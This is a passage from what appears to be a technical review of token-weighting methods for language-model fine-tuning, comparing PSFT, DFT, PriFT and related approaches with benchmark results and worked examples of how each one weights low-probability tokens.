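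Zhu, Xie and colleagues directly limit how fast a model learns. Their method, PSFT, compares each token's probability with its value in a recent snapshot of the model. It stops raising the probability once it is 28% higher than in the snapshot, then takes a new snapshot. A token that starts at a probability of 1% needs 16 snapshots to pass 50%. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions and tested it on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks.

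| Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | Following instructions (one of the seven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 59.9% | 73.9% |
| Standard | 48.0% | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 47.0% | 61.3% | 73.0% |

PSFT scored one point lower in mathematics but preserved instruction following, which accounts for about four fifths of its lead on the other benchmarks. Starting with a period of standard fine-tuning raised the mathematics score to 48.2% but lowered instruction following to 55.1%. A team that cares only about the target task therefore has little reason to use PSFT, unless it plans to continue with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from PSFT was ahead on both groups of benchmarks.

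### What a low probability means

All of these methods treat a low probability as a sign that a token is not worth learning. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) objects that such a token may be either an essential step that the model doesn't know yet or noise, such as an error or an arbitrary choice of words. Probability alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, and a weight that is never negative can weaken training toward an error but can't train the model away from it.

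Some evidence suggests that much of the noise is arbitrary wording. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT training were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so DFT had not trained the model to copy the style of the solutions. A quality score that rewards style would have the opposite effect. DFT's effect depends on the subject, however. In a set of medical facts, the tokens with the lowest probabilities may well be drug names.

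Some newer methods add a second signal. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) combines a token's probability with the entropy of the model's prediction. If a token has a probability of 20% and the rest is spread over dozens of similar words, the choice hardly matters. If the model instead gives 75% to a single alternative, either the model or the example is wrong, and entropy doesn't show which.

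Another rule in the survey of fine-tuning for reasoning makes the weight proportional to exp(−loss/λ), where the temperature λ is the median loss in the batch. Since the loss is −log p, this equals p^(1/λ), and DFT is the case λ = 1. A token with the median loss always gets 37% of the weight of a token the model is certain of. But as the model improves, λ falls, and a token with a given probability below 1 gets less weight. At a median loss of 0.1, the weight is p¹⁰, so a token with probability 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a token the model is certain of.

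*PriFT* (2026) computes its weights from the pretrained model instead of the one in training. Keeping the weights fixed stops the feedback that sharpens DFT, but it makes the result depend on the quality of the original predictions. Suppose 60% of the examples choose word A and 40% choose word B, while the pretrained model gives A a probability of 30% and B 70%. With those probabilities as weights, a tabular policy would learn to choose A only 39% of the time, even though most of the examples choose it. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to improve the predictions by computing the weights with a frozen copy of the original model that also receives privileged information, which the model in training does not get. If that information points to the right answer, the frozen copy should no longer give a low probability to an essential but surprising step.

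A team without such information can still check most directly by reading the data. It can list a hundred tokens from the least probable tenth of its examples and sort them into errors, arbitrary wording and things the model should learn. If the last group is large, as it probably would be for a company's internal product names, the standard loss is the safer choice, even if the average probability is high.
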